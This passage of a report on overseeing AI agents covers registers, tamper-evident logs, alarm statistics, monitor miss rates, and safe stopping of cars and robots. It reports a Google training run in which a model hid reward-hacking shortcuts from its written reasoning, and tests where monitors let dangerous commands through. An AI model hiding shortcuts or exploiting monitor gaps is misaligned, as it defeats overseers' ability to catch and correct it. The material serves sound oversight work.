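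The EU's database of high-risk AI covers only the uses listed in the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 71*), so neither the taxi nor the purchasing agent would appear in it. Secure Privacy (2026), a vendor of compliance software, notes that systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Developers register a product once, and only public bodies have to register that they use it. The database would therefore show that a hiring system exists, but not which companies run it.

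It is unclear when the duty to register begins. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk rules for listed uses until 2 December 2027. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit, carries a report that the amendments did not move the separate article on registration, which could mean that companies had to register by 2 August 2026. Secure Privacy gives the date as December 2027. The later date is easier to defend because the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed, and until they apply it is hard to say what a company would have to register.

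The amendments also created gaps. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its developer substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company's hiring system could therefore stay out of the database for years. Developers who decide that a system for a listed use is not high-risk must still register it, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or name the countries where they offer it. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

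In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011 that had asked banks to record each model's purpose, inputs, restrictions, condition and responsible staff. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* still lists an inventory among the core parts of managing model risk. But the new guidance is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's statement that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices, according to KPMG (2026), and they plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, which the guidance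 leaves out. A bank that lets an AI agent make payments would be wise to add it to its inventory without waiting for regulators.

### Models that anyone can download

When a company uses a model over the internet, the developer receives every request, knows which account sent it, and can withdraw a faulty version. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then download them and run the model on their own machines, and these copies need not send any data back to the developer. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI says the adoption of such models is inherently hard to measure.

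In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen compared the models with Huawei network equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They consider models harder to trace than equipment because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products.

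Outsiders can miss a model that a company runs. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It runs them on servers in the United States and pays Alibaba nothing, so neither a contract nor an invoice would reveal them. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public found out only because an independent developer recognised it. DoorDash counted 25 Chinese model families in use, but included only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. Running costs are a poor guide to risk, since an agent that costs $50 a month could still have a high payment limit.

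A digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy of a model, but it changes completely if someone compresses the model or retrains it even slightly. Investigators can also compare how two models answer unusual questions, but this gives them probable matches rather than proof. The committees therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. This list would help an honest buyer fill in a register, but it would not expose a supplier that leaves a model out or doesn't know what its own supplier used.

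Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports the House committees' warning that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The committees' own evidence is more mixed. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. DoorDash knew which models it had, whereas a country would first have to find them in companies that may have no register, which could take longer than replacing them. The warning is therefore more convincing as an argument for keeping records now than as an estimate of how long removal would take.

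A register can track systems without restricting them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, says that open-weight models lower costs across many industries and has urged lawmakers to preserve access to them (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A company that runs its own copy of a model also controls when the version changes, so it can more easily keep its own register accurate, but tracking that copy is difficult for everyone outside the company.

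### One central register or many

China is planning a central register of agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, its internet regulator's 2026 guide calls for a platform where people can look up an agent's developer, method of deployment, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. The schemes that OpenAI and Cloudflare use have no central list. A website checks an agent's signature against a published key, and inside a company the login service confirms the agent's identity. A shop can use these schemes to identify an agent that visits its website, but a regulator can't use them to find agents before they visit a site.

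A regulator needs to find the affected AI systems when a flaw hits many companies at once. If a widely used model starts approving fraudulent invoices, a central register could show which companies run it and how much their agents can spend. Accident investigators and bystanders would also know whom to call.

But a register detailed enough for that would be dangerous to hold in one place. A thief could use it to find which agents have the largest payment limits and run the weakest model. Live positions of occupied taxis would reveal where passengers live and which clinics they visit. Competitors could learn from a manufacturer's entries who its suppliers are and how much stock it holds. The register would also go out of date quickly, because thousands of operators would have to report every software update, and the regulator couldn't easily tell whether an operator had failed to report an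 update or had made none.

In a federated design, each operator keeps its own detailed register in a common format, while the regulator holds a short index of operators, their emergency contacts and the kinds of system they run. When a model proves faulty, the regulator asks every operator in the index how many units run it and what those units can control in total, and the operators must reply within, say, an hour. The regulator gets current figures without learning details such as who supplies an operator's parts, and a thief can't steal all the registers at once.

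This is the better design for agents inside companies, though it relies on companies to reply honestly and competently. Machines in public places justify a larger central record, because a cyclist hit by a delivery robot has no other way to identify its operator. The public needs only an identifier, as with drones, and the authorities can hold the operator's name. Under either design, the regulator needs the power to inspect some operators without notice, since a company that denies running a model may never have looked for it.

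## Logging an AI agent's actions and raising alarms

A register shows what each agent is able to do. The operator also needs a log of what each agent did, which someone can examine afterwards. Monitors should check those actions as well and raise alarms, so that the operator can learn of trouble in time to limit it.

### What to record

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent needs 400 bearings and a truck delivers 4,000. An investigator can work out what went wrong if the log contains the following.

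| Record | In this invented case |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Version 12 of the agent's instructions, with a target of two weeks' stock |
| Data read | The stock count, and a saved copy of the supplier's catalogue page |
| Written reasoning | A remark that the price had risen tenfold but the supplier was approved |
| Tool call | A request to pay $9,200 for a quantity of 400 |
| Checks | Supplier approved; order under the $10,000 cap; no alarm |
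| Effects | The payment service's receipt, and the warehouse's count of 4,000 bearings |

The catalogue page shows that the supplier had started selling bearings in boxes of ten, so the agent's order for 400 was for 400 boxes. An investigator with only the tool call would see an order for 400 and blame the supplier. The log should include a copy of the page because the supplier can change the original. Records of the order's effects should come from the payment service and the warehouse, not from the agent's own report.

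Bengio and colleagues would also log the plans an agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it. They would make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the logs consistent when several agents share a job. A job number passed from agent to agent would let an investigator link the records.

The agent must not be able to rewrite its log. A separate logging service can add to each entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The company should keep the latest fingerprint elsewhere, or an intruder could rebuild the whole chain. It also has to restrict who can read the log. Bengio and colleagues report Google's warning that logs attract attackers because they can contain sensitive inputs. They also report OpenAI's suggestion to give users a simpler ledger of what an agent did on their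 behalf, so they can check its work without approving every step. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

Recording everything an agent does is expensive. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, and that several companies hold the data and do not share them. They recommend less detailed logs, and point out that network engineers record perhaps one packet of data in 1,000.

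Logging only a sample of an agent's actions can reveal common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. If an agent takes ten harmful actions among a million in a day, a random sample of one action in 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing any of them. A company can safely sample the agent's searches and file reads, but it should record every payment, deletion and change of permissions.

### When to check, and who answers

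A check before an action can prevent harm, but it delays the action and can't take the result into account. A check afterwards can use the result and take longer. Some problems appear only across many actions, such as a supplier's prices rising slightly with each order. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 report by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. According to a summary by RWATimes (2026), the report recommends stricter checks where the stakes are higher, the action is harder to reverse, or the agent has more freedom to choose its tools.

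The company therefore needs to check the purchasing agent's payments before they are made, while staff can review its choice of suppliers once a week. The company also has to decide what happens if the monitor crashes. Payments can usually wait until the monitor is working again, but physical machines need a different default because a moving car, for example, cannot wait.

Each alarm should go to a named person who understands the work and has the power to stop the agent. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a reviewer at the bank may have to tell a defensible judgement about a client from a discriminatory one, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. The alarm needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody replies. The manufacturer might hold a suspicious order for two hours, pass it to a second buyer, and cancel it if neither responds. If the line is about to run out of bearings,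 cancelling could cost more than a bad order, so the company should consider the stock level when choosing the rule.

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, has an automatic version of such a rule. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a monitor checks risky commands before they run. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and alerts the user. If no user is present, it ends the session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry by the agent, and nobody has to step in.

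### Rules, statistics, models and people

| Monitor | Speed | Cost | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Milliseconds or less | Almost nothing | Whatever someone thought to forbid |
| Statistical detector | Milliseconds for one odd action; hundreds of actions for a gradual change | Low | Unusual amounts, times or failure rates |
| Model-based monitor | Often a second or more | From about 1% to over 20% of the cost of running the model it watches | Harm that depends on context, with some misses |
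| Human review | Minutes to days | Highest per action | Problems that need judgement or local knowledge, in a small number of actions |

The bearings order shows how the monitors differ. A fixed rule would allow the order because $9,200 is below the cap, just as a trading limit would pass any order under its threshold. A statistical detector would flag it because the agent normally pays about $920 for bearings, but would not flag a fraudulent order of the usual size. A second language model could detect that the bearings come in boxes of ten if it received the catalogue page. Only a person might know that the factory will stop using those bearings next month.

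Fixed rules can be very fast. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, mention a Microsoft toolkit that enforces its rules in less than a millisecond. Some model-based monitors are also fast because they use a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally to estimate whether something is wrong. Barclays has built a research system of this general kind to flag agents that are about to do something risky, according to Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*. A probe requires access to the model's internals. A company that uses a model over the internet usually lacks this access, so it has to rely on the developer or run an open-weight model instead.

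Human review often catches far fewer dangerous actions than it appears to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the programming agent and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and Anthropic's monitor caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more requests.

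Anthropic was preparing to make the monitor its default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were also working on a practice project, and people may take more care with their own files. But real users approve 97% of these requests, which suggests that many have stopped reading them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, so people may review better when they get a few substantial questions, although they may also reject plans as a matter of taste.

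Adding the testers to the monitor would have helped very little, because they caught only six commands that the monitor missed. Together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but points out that the monitor still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

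### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general,

share of alarms that are true = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f),

where b is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags.

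Catching more of the harmful actions hardly changes this, since a monitor that caught all ten would still raise about 1,010 alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.0009%.

Reviewing 1,009 alarms a day at five minutes each would take 84 hours, enough work for ten or eleven full-time reviewers. The reviewers would also learn that almost every alarm is false, and could start to dismiss alarms without looking. Computer security teams already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones, and that 71% of those who work in security operations centres experience burnout.

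The company can reduce false alarms by running the monitor only on the riskier actions. Suppose only 10,000 of the million actions can move money or change a supplier's details, and all ten harmful actions are among them. If the company runs the same monitor on only those actions, it gets nine true alarms and about ten false ones. Fixed rules can select which actions to monitor. For example, Anthropic's software lets its programming agent read files and edit the current project without running the monitor, because reading changes nothing and the user can undo the edits.

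Reviewing the alarms cannot show how many harmful actions a monitor misses, and a random sample of unflagged actions would contain too few harmful ones to estimate the number. The company therefore needs to plant known bad actions, preferably ones the monitor's builders have never seen. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's monitor this way and kept some of its cases secret. After Anthropic improved the monitor, the miss rate on Apollo's cases fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed those cases to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

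### A cheap check before a costly one

A company can also run a cheap check on every action and a more accurate, expensive one on whatever the first check flags. The average cost per action is

C = c₁ + qc₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and q is the share of actions that reach the second.

Suppose the first check catches 95% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. In the example above, it passes about 10,000 actions to the second check, including nine or ten harmful ones. The second check costs a hundred times as much per action, catches 95% of the harmful actions it receives, and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The company still gets about nine true alarms, but about 100 false ones instead of 1,000. Using both checks costs about a fiftieth as much as running the second check on everything.

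The second check will remove fewer false alarms if it flags the same harmless orders as the first. It also cannot catch anything the first one missed, a weakness that *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, notes in its discussion of monitoring costs. The first check therefore has to flag too much rather than too little.

Anthropic has used two-stage checks to reduce the computation needed to screen conversations with its Claude models for help with weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system added 23.7% to the computation required, whereas the newer one adds about 1%. The refusal rate for harmless requests also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05%.

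*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows where the compute savings came from. In an intermediate design, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of conversations. If one run of the second check is one unit of compute, the first check used 0.33 units per conversation and the second averaged 0.10. The first therefore accounted for 77% of the total, and making the second more efficient would have saved little. The researchers instead replaced the first check with a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the numbers it uses, and added another probe to the second check. The resulting system used about one-eighth as much compute as the intermediate design. The researchers had also moved to newer classifiers and more efficient software, so two-stage checking does not account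 for all the savings.

Google found similar savings when it screened requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the probe classifies clear cases as harmful or harmless and sends only uncertain ones to a language model. One such combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, and better designs only partly solved the wider problem of unfamiliar inputs. A company should therefore retest a probe whenever its agents start a new kind of work.

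Both systems check conversations, so a company cannot assume that checking an agent's actions will also add 1% overhead. Anthropic's monitor for its programming agent is a closer comparison and has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons about whatever the first flags.

| | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
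| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also clears some harmful actions that the first had caught. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. At these rates, a million actions with ten harmful ones would produce about 4,000 alarms, of which about eight would be true.

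### An alarm for a rising failure rate

An agent can also get slightly worse at everything, perhaps after a model update, without doing anything alarming enough for a monitor to flag. Suppose the manufacturer accepts a 0.1% failure rate in its purchasing agent's orders and wants to know if the rate has risen to 0.5%. If staff ran an ordinary statistical test each day with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would get a false alarm about every twenty days.

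A better method keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each order, staff multiply the score by a likelihood ratio, the probability of that result at a 0.5% failure rate divided by its probability at 0.1%:

- after a failure, 0.005 / 0.001 = 5
- after a success, 0.995 / 0.999 ≈ 0.996

A score of 20 or more triggers an alarm. Two failures in the first 57 orders would be enough, as would three in the first 459 or four in the first 861.

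If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the agent runs. At that rate, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995 / 0.999) = 1. If staff freeze each healthy agent's score once it reaches 20, the average score across many such agents stays at 1. No score can fall below zero, so if more than one agent in twenty reached 20, those agents alone would push the average above 1. The limit applies to each agent separately, so a company with 100 healthy agents could eventually get about five false alarms.

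To estimate how quickly the alarm catches a real problem, take logarithms. At a true failure rate of 0.5%, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of

0.005 × ln 5 + 0.995 × ln(0.995 / 0.999) ≈ 0.00406

per order. The score has to reach ln 20, or about 3.00, which takes about 740 orders on average. This standard approximation is slightly optimistic. The score can reach 20 only on a failure, which usually carries it well past 20, and allowing for that extra rise brings the average to about 890. An agent that places 100,000 orders a year would get there in a little over three days.

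These figures apply only if the failure rate is 0.5% from the start. If the agent first places 5,000 orders at the acceptable rate, its score will typically fall to around 0.000006, and the alarm will need nearly 4,000 more orders to detect a rise to 0.5%. Staff can prevent this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The alarm then detects the higher rate within about 640 orders on average, but the 5% guarantee no longer holds. An agent failing at the acceptable rate would set off a false alarm about once every 11,500 orders, or every six weeks at this pace. That frequency is reasonable if each alarm takes an afternoon to investigate.

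Staff also have to find failures before they can count them. They may not notice a wrong order until the truck arrives, and if they check only one order in ten, the first version of the alarm will take about a month instead of three days to detect the problem.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor that reads this text may find a bad plan before the agent carries it out, and an investigator can use the text to understand a mistake. But the text is not a reliable record of why the model acted.

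Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs are a good measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled.

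In a similar Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). This was one small run, and the percentages could be quite different in a production model. Even before the penalty took effect, the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned.

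Companies also cannot assume that written reasoning will stay as useful as it is now. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it a significant but fragile opportunity for oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models indicate that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Developers may not notice such a change at first. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but that the benchmark for this ability did not exist when Google released the model.

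Companies should therefore record the reasoning and investigate any bad plan in it, but they should not treat harmless reasoning as proof that an action is safe. A second monitor can judge the action without the reasoning. Anthropic's monitor for its programming agent receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent's explanations cannot influence the verdict. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor performed worse when it also received the agent's messages and the data the agent had read. Without them, however, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. For the same reason, a monitor of this kind would have missed the boxes of ten on the catalogue page.

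### Monitoring or tighter limits

Srikumar, who leads AI safety work at the Partnership on AI, and Nguyen, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in July 2026 that regulators and developers are relying on monitoring that is not yet mature enough for the number of agents in use. They report that the share of agent tools that can take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. In March, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone stopped it. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to monitor each agent according to its risk instead of their engineering budget, so an agent that checks loan applications would get much more scrutiny than one that summarises meetings. They also want a common format for logs, with privacy protections built in from the start.

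Some developers already monitor agents on a large scale. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI checks all tool use by outside customers of its Astra model for signs of misalignment, and that this takes significant computing power. But OpenAI does not know how many bearings a factory needs, so its monitoring cannot replace the manufacturer's own.

Critics of this approach argue that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. Tuan and Sanyal say that monitoring after deployment allows intervention only once harm has occurred, and that human approval creates bottlenecks. Their first point does not apply to a monitor that checks actions before they are carried out, but such a monitor still misses some harmful actions. A restriction does not rely on detection in this way. For example, a payment service can refuse every order above $10,000 without anyone having to recognise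 which ones are harmful.

Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits work only against predicted failures, and that monitoring is for the rest. Tuan and Sanyal's own example partly supports this. A Vietnamese bank was testing an agent that compared new customers with a United Nations sanctions list. The agent failed to match two names because a faulty setting removed Vietnamese accents. Tighter permissions would not have prevented this, since clearing customers was the agent's job. But a monitor that relied on the same setting would have missed the names too. The bank found the fault through simulated cases, before the agent's decisions took effect.

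Limits should come first, because they cap the loss even when every monitor fails and an agent with fewer permissions takes fewer actions that need checking. The purchasing agent's limits would still have let it spend $9,200 on bearings the factory did not need. A simple statistical check on the price could have held that order until a buyer looked at it.

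## Monitoring and safely stopping physical machines

A monitor for a machine has to predict danger early and have a safe action ready, because the machine may keep moving while the monitor runs its checks. If those checks take one second, a car at 45 mph travels another 20 metres before it even starts to brake. A payment service, by contrast, can hold a suspicious order until someone has looked at it.

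### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers can rarely prove that a learned driving model will always behave safely. Runtime assurance lets them use such a model without that proof. The model controls the machine while a simpler monitor, which engineers can check thoroughly, predicts whether the machine is about to cross a safety boundary. If it is, the monitor hands control to a fallback before the machine crosses the boundary.

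The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Engineers could use it to stop a taxi from hitting whatever is ahead in its lane, as follows.

1. They state the boundary. Here, the gap to the object ahead must never reach zero.
2. They write a fallback controller that is simple enough to analyse completely. This one brakes firmly in a straight line.
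3. They calculate the recovery region, which is every combination of speed and gap from which the fallback can still stop the car in time.
4. On the road, the learned model proposes a new command many times a second. Before each command takes effect, the monitor calculates where the car could be by the next check.
5. If the car would still be in the recovery region, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the fallback takes control.
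6. The fallback keeps control until the car is well inside the region again, or until a person has checked it. Without this margin, control could switch back and forth several times a second.

The car starts inside the recovery region, and the monitor passes only commands that keep it there until the next check. The fallback can therefore always stop the car, whatever commands the learned model sends. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the fallback and the region, but not the model.

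Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had sophisticated new flight software and a backup based on the older 747's. US Air Force F-16 fighters have used a similar principle since 2014, with the pilot in place of the sophisticated software. A backup system predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a map of the terrain, and takes over at the last moment if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system has saved several pilots, including at least one who had lost consciousness.

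The guarantee fails if the monitor measures the gap incorrectly or the brakes are weaker than engineers assumed. The monitor needs its own sensor, such as radar, so it doesn't share the learned model's blind spots. Its boundary must be something it can measure, such as a gap in metres. Simplex is therefore much better suited to preventing collisions with solid objects than to handling hazards that depend on understanding a scene.

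A very cautious boundary can also be dangerous. Dangerous moments are rare, so most alarms may be false, and a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. The California State Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, though that figure does not show how many involved needless braking. US regulators investigated Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi company, over hard braking and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

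### How early the alarm has to come

The stopping-distance formula used earlier to set a speed limit also shows when the fallback must take over. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a half-second delay and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the distance is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33 ≈ 43 metres.

An alarm 30 metres from an object comes too late to prevent a crash. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes take hold, brakes over the remaining 20, and hits the object at about 28 mph. Even with an alarm at 40 metres, the car still hits it at about 14 mph.

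The monitor has to act before the gap shrinks to 43 metres. If it checks ten times a second, the car can travel 2 metres between checks. If its sensor can also overstate the gap by 2 metres, the handover should come at about 47 metres. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the stopping distance rises to 77 metres before those margins are added, so the monitor needs an estimate of the current grip.

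Braking decisions need a fast, fixed calculation because a language model is too slow to make them. Slower models are suitable for less urgent checks, such as whether a warehouse robot is making progress with its task.

### Unfamiliar conditions, conflicting sensors and lost signals

A learned model may perform poorly on scenes unlike its training data and still produce a definite command. A detector can compare the numbers the model computes for the current scene with those from its training scenes, and raise an alarm if they differ too much. But it may raise an alarm at a carnival float that is easy to avoid and miss ice on an ordinary street, because it measures how unusual a scene is rather than how dangerous.

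Researchers have had some success in detecting when a robot's task is going wrong. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia et al., 2024) combined two detectors on robots that had learned from human demonstrations. A fast statistical check flagged erratic movement, in which a robot's successive plans contradicted one another. A slower model checked camera images for lack of progress, because a robot can move smoothly and still fail at its task. Together, the detectors caught 18% more failures than either did alone. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) trained a small detector on the internal activations of robot-control models, much like the probes that screen conversations. The detector could also flag failures in tasks it had not been trained on.

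Such detectors need an alarm threshold, which engineers can set from successful runs. In a simple version, they record the highest alarm score from each of 99 successful runs and use the 95th lowest as the threshold. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the runs, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, which is when a detector is most useful, and the method does not limit missed failures.

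A robot can complete its task and hit a person on the way, so predicting task failures, such as a dropped cup, is not enough to prevent injuries. The robot still needs separate limits on speed and force.

Two sensors can reveal that one of them is wrong, but not which one. A third allows a majority vote. A car can often act safely without knowing which sensor is wrong. If its radar detects an object 40 metres ahead and its camera does not, the car can slow down until they agree. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software acted on one faulty sensor and ignored a second of the same type. Sensors that agree can also both be wrong, for example when thick fog blinds a camera and a laser scanner together.

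A machine also can't depend on a remote stop command, which may never arrive. Instead, the control centre can send a short signal several times a second, and the machine can start its fallback when the signals stop. In letters published by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, who investigated remote assistance, Waymo says its cars are designed to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection. Its competitors Motional and Nuro describe similar fallbacks. Pulling over works for one car, but if a phone network fails across a district, every car there may need a place to stop at the same time.

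Remote staff are too slow to prevent a collision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, and a complete answer takes seconds. A car at 45 mph travels 100 metres in five seconds. Waymo says its cars can reject advice from these staff, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, questions how well this protection works. It cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car's monitor should therefore apply the same rules to human advice as to the learned model's commands.

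### Why switching off can be dangerous

A January 2026 draft of the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a car's minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition", but some machines become unstable when they stop.

| Machine | Usual safe stop | What must keep working | How a bad stop causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Slow down, leave the traffic lane and park | Steering, brakes, lights | Blocks an ambulance, or a vehicle hits it from behind |
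| Drone | Hover briefly, then fly home or land | Motors, position sensing, enough battery | Falls on someone |
| Factory arm | Brake to a standstill, then cut motor power | Brakes and gripper | Drops its load or keeps someone pinned |
| Laboratory robot | Stop adding chemicals and turn off the heat | Cooling, stirring, ventilation | A reaction overheats |

A drone that loses power 50 metres up hits the ground about three seconds later at roughly 70 mph, ignoring air resistance. Drones also can't hover indefinitely, so a drone must begin its fallback while the battery still has enough charge to land.

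Cutting the power to a factory arm immediately makes sense if its controls have failed, but the arm may sag before its brakes hold, and a suction gripper may drop its load. A controlled stop avoids both problems by keeping the power on until the arm is still. If the arm has trapped someone, locking its brakes keeps that person trapped, so workers need a way to release the brakes by hand.

In a laboratory, the emergency stop should halt the robot and the pumps without shutting off the cooling. In 2007 a chemical reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida lost its cooling, and the resulting explosion killed four people. AI agents may soon control more equipment of this kind. Zhu and Cai report that in August 2026 Anthropic previewed a standard that would let agents find and operate devices from different makers. A universal "off" command would be risky because it could safely stop a microscope but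 not a reactor. Each device needs its own safe state that its controller can reach without the agent's help.

Even pulling over can be the wrong response for a car. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. After a collision, a car should stay still until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath it.

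### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, a car also sends a request to remote staff and waits for them to confirm that it can cross.

Waymo (2026) described the power outage in a filing to the CPUC. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began recalling cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm the cars' confirmation requests rose far above normal, and cars waited at dark junctions for replies. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

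By then, the stopped cars were obstructing emergency crews. At 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

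Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the other cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, including two that emergency workers moved. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops rather than cars.

Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, as well as stops at dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Neither figure measures how long the cars blocked the road, because each stop counts once, however long it lasts. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

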